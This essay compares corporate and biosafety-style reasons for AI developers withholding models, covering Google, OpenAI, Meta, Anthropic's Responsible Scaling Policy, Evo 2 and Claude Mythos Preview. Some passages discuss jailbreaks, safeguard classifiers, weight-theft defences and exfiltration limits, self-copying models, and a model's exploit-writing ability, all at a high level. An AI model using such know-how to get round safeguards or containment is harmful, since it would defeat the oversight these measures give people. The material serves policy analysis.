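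Google's reviewers considered how much harm a technology could do, whether people outside Google were close to the same result, and whether anyone could detect or block misuse. If nobody could, Google might hold the work back until someone found a "fix". They also asked whether guidance on responsible use would mostly alert bad actors. Waiting for a fix resembles practice in software security, and the worry about alerting bad actors resembles Bostrom's attention hazard. But Google had fought spammers and hackers for years and could have developed both ideas on its own.

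Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes the review of a method Google researchers had found for adapting a speech system to a new voice with much less data. The method could help people who had lost their voices, but a criminal might use it to imitate someone or fool a voice-activated lock. The reviewers judged the danger limited, because the method needed good recordings and listeners could still tell the difference. Google published the paper but decided not to release the models or the code for building such systems, "due to the risk of overall harm". It still planned to put protected versions on phones, so the decision is consistent with both caution and a wish to keep a useful product to itself.

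Facial recognition is a better test because Google gave up something it could have sold. Google wrote in the white paper that it had so far chosen not to offer a general facial recognition API, citing unresolved technical and policy questions and the danger of extreme surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services, so Google was leaving revenue to competitors, not protecting a secret.

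Concern for its reputation may still explain Google's decision. Google had published its AI principles in June 2018 after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The public had also objected to Duplex, a Google system that telephoned restaurants without saying it was a machine. Selling surveillance tools a few months later could have set off more protests. In that case, the decision was ordinary risk management, though it depended on employees caring about misuse. The concern about surveillance also has little to do with FHI's main subjects.

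### Why Google held back its chatbot

In 2021, Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, and warned that people might misuse it. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two Google chatbot researchers, wanted the company to do more with chatbots. Hummel's *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that executives repeatedly turned them down, saying their work did not meet Google's safety standards. Both researchers left in 2021. In August 2022, Google let the public try a limited version of LaMDA.

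That November, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to produce text or images "en masse without any controls" and that it would not be responsible to drive this. He gave the interview four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*), so he wasn't making an excuse for having lost to it. This makes his statement more credible than what Google said afterwards.

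In December, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively. He also mentioned factual errors, bias and toxicity, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. His answer is good evidence that reputation mattered, because he was speaking to colleagues rather than the public and gave a less admirable reason than responsibility.

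The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, adds two more commercial reasons. A chatbot that gave a single answer would leave less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make Google liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethics team, said Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, so she was not a neutral witness, but her explanation is close to Dean's.

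Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release, declaring a "code red" and proposing a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm. The New York Times saw a presentation in which Google promised to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Fortune (2023) reported that selected testers would get Bard first and that the public would get it in the following weeks.

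There is no sign that Google learned in those weeks that chatbots were safer than it had thought. It might have reasoned that holding back LaMDA no longer protected anyone, because people could now misuse ChatGPT instead. That would explain releasing a chatbot, but it is a weaker explanation for the promise to accept more risk.

In the same month, Dean told his staff at Google to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Google was now releasing a product it had considered risky while withholding papers it would once have published. Competition explains both changes more easily than fear of misuse does.

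### GPT-4 and the order of reasons

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long technical report that omitted most of what such reports normally contain, including the model's size, its design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI gave its reason in a single sentence, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It said it would share more details with some outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

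Some of the missing details could have helped a careless developer build a similar model, which is a valid safety reason for withholding them. Competitors would have wanted the same details. Preventing misuse by ordinary criminals is a poor explanation for the omissions, because knowing how many processors OpenAI used would not help anyone commit fraud.

That spring, an interviewer at Stanford asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he answers that models were not yet capable enough for safety to have driven the decision, and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He expected safety to become the obvious reason later, when an AI might be able to set up and run a biological laboratory by itself. He had told The Verge much the same in March, adding that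 OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

Sutskever's answer is unusually good evidence because he had good reason to give a more flattering one. It also changes how his 2016 email looks. In that email, he gave safety as the only reason for becoming less open, but by his own account, competition became a reason before safety did.

Safety played some part in the GPT-4 release. In the accompanying document on the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety work before launch, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. Bostrom and many others in the existential-risk community had written about such races. Delaying a finished product for months is expensive, so the delay is better evidence of a safety motive than the secrecy about hardware. But some of the delay would have been necessary for any product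 intended for Microsoft's customers.

### Meta's open models

Meta faced similar risks and made the opposite choice, though it was cautious at first. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that Blenderbot, a chatbot Meta released three months before ChatGPT, was boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, an AI tool for summarizing science, after three days of criticism. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week.

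In July 2023 Meta, the leading advocate of openness, published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mostly a handful of Meta's largest competitors, needed special permission. Meta also showed a little restraint by holding back one of the four sizes, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test that model enough for dangerous behaviour.

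In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta released its model weights. He said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that outside developers would improve them. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology, and he argued that open models were safer because many people could examine them. Company risk management can therefore lead to openness as well as secrecy. That makes it a weak explanation if it means only that companies do what suits them, but it also makes a testable prediction that companies that sell access should keep their weights private, while those that earn money elsewhere should be more willing to publish them.

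Meta's later behaviour roughly fits. In February 2025 it said it would not release a model that posed a high risk of helping with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons unless it could reduce the danger. That July, after spending heavily to recruit researchers and catch up with rivals, it became more doubtful about openness in general. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. On a call with investors the same day, he wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released a model called Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

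Zuckerberg gave investors both reasons, as the GPT-4 report does. His remark is less of an admission than Sutskever's, though, because investors like to hear that a company is protecting its lead.

### What companies did when rivals released

Rivals' releases offer the closest thing to an experiment on these motives.

| What the company held back | What rivals did | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
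| Google: a general facial recognition API | Amazon and Microsoft sold one | Still declined in 2019 |
| OpenAI: GPT-3's weights | An international group published BLOOM, a model of about the same size, in July 2022 | Kept the weights private |
| Google: a public chatbot | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Announced Bard in February 2023 |
| OpenAI: the weights of any new large language model | The Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model in January 2025 | Published two models' weights in August 2025 |

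Competition did not end all restraint. The best example is Google's refusal to sell facial recognition while other companies profited from it. Google may have refused on principle or because it feared objections from its own staff.

The safety explanation fits GPT-3 less well. Once anyone could download BLOOM, publishing GPT-3's weights would have added less to what criminals could do, although GPT-3 was better at many tasks. A developer concerned only with misuse might have considered publishing them. OpenAI, which was still selling access to GPT-3, did not publish them.

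DeepSeek's success had a more visible effect on OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman admitted in January that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. An executive at the software company Databricks thought an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. Before publishing two open models in August, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that they added little to what other open models could already do. Competition probably made OpenAI want to release the models, and the test results helped it decide that doing so was acceptable.

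### Whether a commercial motive discredits a safety reason

A company can profit from secrecy and still be right about the danger. OpenAI's finances have no bearing on whether GPT-3 could help a spammer. Google's caution about chatbots was commercially convenient, but it also concerned a real defect. Dean gave a commercial reason for it, warning that a chatbot's mistakes could embarrass the company. Two months later, an advertisement for Bard showed it making a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

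People may also sincerely believe a reason that serves their financial interests. Ghahramani gave responsibility as his reason before ChatGPT made Google's caution look like a mistake, and nothing in the later reports shows that he was insincere. At most, evidence of a commercial motive suggests that the company would have acted the same way without the safety reason. Even this may not follow, since Google's executives may have needed both reasons to resist researchers as eager as Shazeer.

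The distinction matters less to someone who has to rely on the company's restraint, because a true safety reason offers little protection if the company acts on it only while doing so is profitable. Google knew about the faults of chatbots in November 2022 and still knew in February 2023, when it decided to accept more risk. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that later, after Google's AI-written search results had also made embarrassing mistakes, the head of Google Search told employees that the company would not hold back new features because of "occasional problems".

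## Anthropic's safety levels and the withholding of biological data

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set rules for deciding in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, or even to train. "Scaling" here means making models more capable. The policy also introduced AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic (2023) described as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels.

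Few AI developers have cited biology so directly as a model. If the H5N1 dispute shaped any company's release decisions, this policy is a likely place to find evidence of it.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Since 1984, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH have published a manual describing the biosafety levels. The levels grew out of containment rules that NIH wrote after the Asilomar conference. To choose a level, a laboratory considers how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. Anthropic's safety levels work the same way, but depend on what a model can do.

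| Level | Biosafety | AI safety, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill; basic hygiene at an open bench | A language model from 2018 or a chess program; no precautions |
| **2** | Microbes such as salmonella that cause disease but rarely spread through the air; limited access, with cabinets for work that could cause splashes or spray | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use; protection against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests |
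| **3** | Microbes such as tuberculosis that can cause serious disease when inhaled; all work in cabinets, inward airflow, two sets of doors | Substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously; weights that criminals are unlikely to be able to steal, intensive testing by experts before release |
| **4** | Often fatal microbes such as Ebola, usually without a good treatment; sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply | Not yet defined |

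By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. While training a more powerful successor, it would have had to do the following:

1. Test the partly trained model at least every three months for signs of level 3 abilities, leaving a margin for further growth.
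2. If the signs appeared, pause training until the weights were secure enough for level 3, because a thief could misuse a model that nobody had released.
3. Write the tests for level 4 before resuming.
4. Have experts try to get catastrophic help from the finished model, and release it only if they failed.

Anthropic admitted that the comparison with biology was imperfect. Ebola existed before anyone designed a laboratory for it, but nobody had yet built a level 4 model, so the company would be "building the airplane while flying it".

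A larger gap in the comparison is that biosafety has no counterpart to the half of Anthropic's policy that deals with release, because laboratories don't offer their microbes to the public. Biosafety also deals mostly with preventing accidents, while Anthropic was worried about thieves and malicious users as well. A model copying itself and getting out of control, which Anthropic also worried about, is closer to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

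Many of the precautions at level 3 came from software security rather than biosafety. The 2023 policy called for a vulnerability disclosure process and a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 plans added payments to outsiders who found flaws, patches for new jailbreaks, simulated break-ins and fake model weights to lure thieves.

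### Containment and publication

Biosafety rules cover how a laboratory keeps a microbe from infecting its staff or escaping, while dual-use governance covers which experiments scientists should do and how much of the results they should publish. The H5N1 papers show how little the two overlap. Fouchier and Kawaoka had both used level 3 laboratories with extra precautions. Some scientists thought the altered viruses belonged at level 4, but moving them there would not have helped the NSABB decide whether to recommend publishing the methods.

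Anthropic borrowed the idea of its safety levels from biosafety. The levels set conditions for storing a model's weights and letting people use the model. They do not cover what researchers may publish, so the controversy over publishing H5N1 research explains little about them.

Advice that did draw on the dual-use debate was quite different. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues wrote around the time of GPT-4's release, reviewed how biologists, security researchers and nuclear scientists handle sensitive findings. It retold the H5N1 dispute and cited Bostrom on the unilateralist's curse. It recommended that AI companies set up review boards for catastrophic risk, fill in a questionnaire before publishing a finding or sharing a model, and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, presumably so that researchers could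 later prove who had made a finding first. There is no sign that Anthropic used this advice in designing its levels.

Wasil and colleagues also noted that Anthropic rarely published research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This reasoning is closer to the policy MIRI announced in 2018 than to anything in biology.

One part of the Responsible Scaling Policy resembles dual-use governance. Anthropic named dangerous abilities in advance and promised to test for them during training, much as the Fink panel had listed experiments that deserved scrutiny, though Anthropic had a closer source for the idea.

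### Who devised the policy

Anthropic wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC Evals was the center's project for testing models for dangerous abilities, led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. In December 2023, ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit, METR. Barnes said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR's policy work included recommending which precautions should follow from which test results.

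A week after Anthropic published its policy, ARC Evals (now METR) explained the framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under the framework, a developer should state which abilities would be too dangerous to handle with its present precautions, test for them, and stop if it finds them before the precautions have improved. For example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help before releasing the model, even to its own staff. If the developer could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to stop building such models until it could.

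METR credited Christiano with much of the framework's content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on its framing and language. It did not mention biosafety levels. The central idea of Anthropic's policy therefore existed in a form that showed no influence from biosafety.

Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million in funding for ARC in 2022. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. ARC Evals was therefore not a very independent adviser. But it was a nonprofit with no model to sell, so commercial caution cannot explain why it came up with the framework, though it may help explain why a company adopted it.

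The people involved had several connections to FHI:

- Amodei and Clark had worked with FHI researchers on the malicious-use report.
- Bostrom had discussed one of Christiano's proposals in *Superintelligence*.
- Open Philanthropy was among FHI's largest funders.
- For its example about biological weapons, ARC Evals cited a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at FHI.

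*Anthropic leadership conversation* is a set of excerpts from a discussion among the company's founders. In the comments, a former member of an OpenAI team recalled that the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities came mostly from Barnes and Jade Leung, who were both on the team in early 2022. The commenter was unsure and allowed that the idea might have come from Anthropic. Leung had earlier helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI, so if the recollection is right, someone trained at FHI helped to start the kind of testing on which Anthropic's policy depends.

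These connections show that the policy's designers knew FHI's work, but not that the work changed the policy. Neither Anthropic nor METR credited FHI with the idea. The evidence that the wider existential-risk community influenced the policy is much stronger, since several of its best-known members designed the framework. They also included dangers that ordinary companies rarely plan for, such as an AI that could cause human extinction.

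Anthropic also wanted competitors to follow its example, as the FHI explanation predicts. It wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the British government's proposals, that it would like every leading developer to adopt such a policy. This is only modest evidence for the FHI explanation, because a company that binds itself has a commercial reason to want the same rules for its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. GovAI is the current name of the centre that Leung helped to found, and it is now independent of Oxford.

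### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its level 3 precautions for the first time. It explained that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could substantially help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the precautions. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at level 2.

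Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after more than nine months and a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. Biosafety officers seldom face this uncertainty about risk, because doctors have already seen what diseases such as tuberculosis do to people.

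Anthropic still sold Opus 4 from the first day under Level 3, but added programs called classifiers that read users' prompts and the model's answers and block those that could help with such weapons. This release restraint was narrow, since most customers could use the model normally. Anthropic also kept the weights private, but it would probably have done so anyway to protect its business.

The new security measures included limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, the closest equivalent at level 3 to a laboratory's double doors. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, for example, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about nine days, so somebody might notice the theft before it was complete.

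Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing the weights. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model through a jailbreak than through a stolen copy. This is plausible, but the timing suggests that the company was also fitting the standard to what it could achieve. Karnofsky wrote that some staff had expected protection against sophisticated employees, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available.

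Karnofsky also provides the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. He believes that the company made its models much harder to jailbreak for these dangerous uses than it otherwise would have. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy required them, and departments with other priorities had to cooperate. Karnofsky helped invent such policies, so he has an interest in their success. But he is probably not just defending the policy, because he also doubts whether the jailbreak work was worth all the effort and worries that the focus on stolen weights led Anthropic to neglect more routine security.

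### What remains of the levels

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains the comparison with biosafety. Anthropic still listed this version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic gradually abandoned its original system of safety levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined a level as a set of precautions and stopped using the term for models. This was closer to the usage in biology, where a level describes the laboratory. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each new level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

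Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses the levels, but only to name precautions on existing models. Anthropic found a fixed list of precautions too rigid for future models, so it now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not cause a catastrophe. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument that regulators require from operators of nuclear plants and some other dangerous facilities.

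The 2026 rewrite also weakened Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training or delay a release whenever its precautions fell behind. In 2023 Anthropic had also said it would not move a model to a lower safety level because competitors' models were just as dangerous. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

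Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models, which it defines roughly as those able to automate AI research. The first is when it clearly leads its competitors, for as long as the lead lasts. The second is when all the competitors close to building such models have strong precautions and Anthropic needs time to match them. The first promise closely follows Bostrom's 2017 argument that only a developer with a comfortable lead is in a position to slow down for safety. By 2026 this idea, associated with FHI, was common and had become a reason for promising less, though Anthropic did not cite Bostrom.

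Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave a practical reason. The old policy implied that more powerful models would need protection from thieves backed by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well build such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting limits on releases that would slow the company almost as much.

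As the company risk management explanation predicts, Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was manageable and changed it when the burden was about to become enormous. Karnofsky defends the change by saying he never expected companies to stop alone. METR's 2023 post supports him, since it suggested that developers allow themselves to continue if rivals were racing ahead, provided they openly admitted that this was unsafe. But Anthropic had advertised the stricter promise, and he concedes that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

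### Whether biosafety guided the design

Anthropic compared its safety levels to biosafety levels in the first version of the policy, so the comparison was not a later justification. The idea could also easily have reached the company without FHI. Biologists learn about biosafety levels early, and Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began his career as a biologist. He does not say that Anthropic's levels came from that experience.

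Anthropic's cumulative levels and its use of the word "containment" for security both follow the model of laboratory biosafety levels. METR's framework did not require numbered levels, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 graded risks from low to critical instead.

But the main decision, to make training and release depend on tests for dangerous abilities, came from Christiano and ARC Evals, not from biosafety. In the published excerpts from the founders' discussion, Tom Brown compares the policy to the US Constitution and Sam McCandlish compares the institutions AI needs to those for car safety. Nobody in the excerpts mentions biosafety, though someone may have in the rest of the conversation.

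In later revisions of the policy, Anthropic objected to grouping abilities into levels and attaching a fixed list of precautions to each, both features it had taken from biosafety, but it kept the tests. Biosafety probably shaped the policy's format and made it easier to explain, while existential-risk researchers supplied the reasoning and security engineers supplied many of the precautions.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

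The genome model Evo 2 is closer to the dual-use tradition in biology. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, developed it with Stanford University, the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. Scientists can use it to predict which mutations are harmful and to design new sequences.

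In February 2025 the developers published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. They had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants). They had done the same for the first Evo model in 2024. When they tested Evo 2 on the kinds of virus they had excluded, it performed poorly, as they intended.

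Before the release, the developers took advice on safety from Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory. She was also one of Evo 2's authors, so this was not an independent review.

The ordinary customs of biology are enough to explain this decision. Scientists had argued for more than a decade about publishing details of dangerous viruses, and Evo 2's developers published nearly everything except the part most likely to help someone misuse it. Commercial caution is a poor explanation, because the Arc Institute gave the model away, and leaving out the viruses made it less useful, including to people who study those viruses to treat the diseases they cause. The government did not require the omission, and even its July 2026 policy leaves most purely computational research alone. FHI's writing on information hazards had spread widely among biosecurity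 specialists by the time of the decision, so it may have had some indirect influence, but it isn't needed to explain the choice.

A group that included Hernandez-Boussard later tested the exclusion and found that further training could restore some of the ability the developers had tried to keep out. The exclusion therefore offers some protection against casual misuse, but much less against a skilled person who has the weights.

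Most of the withheld genomes were already public in scientific databases, as much of the withheld material was in the bird flu dispute. The weights are also public, so the Arc Institute can strengthen the safeguard only in its next model.

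## Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had anything similar. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, described this as a departure from how companies had released their leading models, although OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with selected partners seven years earlier.

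### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

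Mythos Preview was also much better than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing programs that exploit flaws. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Firefox flaws that Mozilla has since patched, it produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

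Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organizations access to the model. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

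### The figures from May

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update with the same main title as the announcement. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

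Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People then had to check each one, report it to the software's maintainers and wait for a patch.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
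| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The number of reported flaws includes some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for the raw findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same rate held for the rest, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 14 percent of those Anthropic had reported. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

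These figures come from a company describing its own product, but outsiders confirmed parts of them. Security firms did most of the checking. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A company trying to impress customers also wouldn't exaggerate how few patches there were. The small number of patches was a good reason for caution, since anyone with the same model could have looked for the thousands of flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

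### Disclosing flaws and withholding the model

Anthropic disclosed each flaw privately to the people who could fix it and, in a separate decision, withheld the model that had found the flaws.

Security practice fully explains the private disclosure. Anthropic cited the industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text changes. When Anthropic later publishes the details, readers can use the hash to check that it had them in April.

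Withholding the model extends this convention from a single flaw to a tool that finds flaws. Security researchers have often published such tools. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Many people feared that intruders would use it, but Farmer and Venema reasoned that administrators needed to see what an intruder could see. Bruce Schneier, however, considered it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and Mythos Preview could write attacks as well as find flaws. A security specialist could therefore have argued for either releasing or withholding the model.

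The case for delay is much stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2. Software makers can patch the flaws the model finds, Anthropic knows whom to contact, and attackers will probably get a similar model before long. Coordinated disclosure makes sense under these conditions, and a company that had never heard of FHI could have concluded from them that it should give defenders a head start.

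Security practice explains Anthropic's condition for ending the restraint less well. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic would have released the model on 6 July, whether or not defenders were ready. Instead it set no release date and used the 90 days only as a deadline for reporting what it had learned. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and that it would make one generally available once it had those safeguards. It was not waiting for software makers to finish their patches. Tying release to precautions is closer to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though Anthropic did not cite the policy in either Glasswing post.

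### Wider access and OpenAI's version

On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that access to the model would grow to about 200 organizations. The new organizations came from 15 countries and worked in areas such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

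A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, with filters that kept it from doing much security work, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted model for approved users. An Anthropic manager admitted that the filters would also block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had kept the weights, so it was able to suspend access unexpectedly on 12 June, as Cyber Security News reported, and restore it later.

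In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more defenders and announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October, it reorganized its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals models with fewer filters, into three tiers. Professionals apply for the tier that suits their work, and all three include Mythos 5.1, the newest Mythos model at the time. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized Access tier.

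By June, OpenAI was similarly vetting researchers and organizations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached the cybersecurity risk level it calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest security abilities to trusted testers.

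In April, Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. It later restricted only part of what Fable 5 could do, and OpenAI then did the same with Astra. Ordinary customers lose much less under a partial restriction, but it depends on filters that can distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. This is difficult because both may ask for the same thing, so Anthropic and OpenAI also check who is asking.

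### Other explanations for withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was dangerous and its safeguards were too weak. The admission about safeguards is believable because it is unflattering. The explanation also fits Anthropic's later conduct, since in June it launched a general model with new filters aimed at security work. But a company that cared only about profit would also want working filters, to avoid lawsuits.

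Anthropic also gained commercially. Its partners included some of the richest potential customers for AI, and their engineers were learning to rely on its model. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that to provide, because the figure was based on the prices it charges customers. Axios reported that by June organizations had spent two months lobbying for access. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. They needed to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that they were careful, and tiered access helps with both.

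However, selling Mythos Preview to everyone in April would presumably have earned Anthropic more at first. Anthropic also gave access to maintainers of open-source software, who had little money to pay for it. Commercial advantage therefore better explains how Anthropic could afford the restraint than why it chose these users.

A shortage of computing power is another possible reason, since large models are expensive to run and a company without enough chips might present rationing as a safety measure. The price of Mythos Preview is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence, because companies also charge what customers will pay. A shortage doesn't explain the filters on Fable 5 well, because Anthropic could have saved computing power by limiting everyone's use, without asking whether a customer was a security professional. It could have contributed to the decision in April, when the public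 could not use Mythos Preview at all.

The announcement raised some of the same suspicion about publicity as GPT-2 had. Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified this time. He checked one of Anthropic's examples and found that OpenBSD had issued a patch on 25 March, two weeks before the announcement, and that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a program for transferring data, who were not trying to sell Mythos Preview and had noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had recently become much better.

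This evidence shows that the danger was real, whereas critics could reasonably doubt that GPT-2 was dangerous. Anthropic may still have welcomed the attention. Publicity would also have served a sincere purpose, because Anthropic wanted software companies to patch faster before other developers had similar models.

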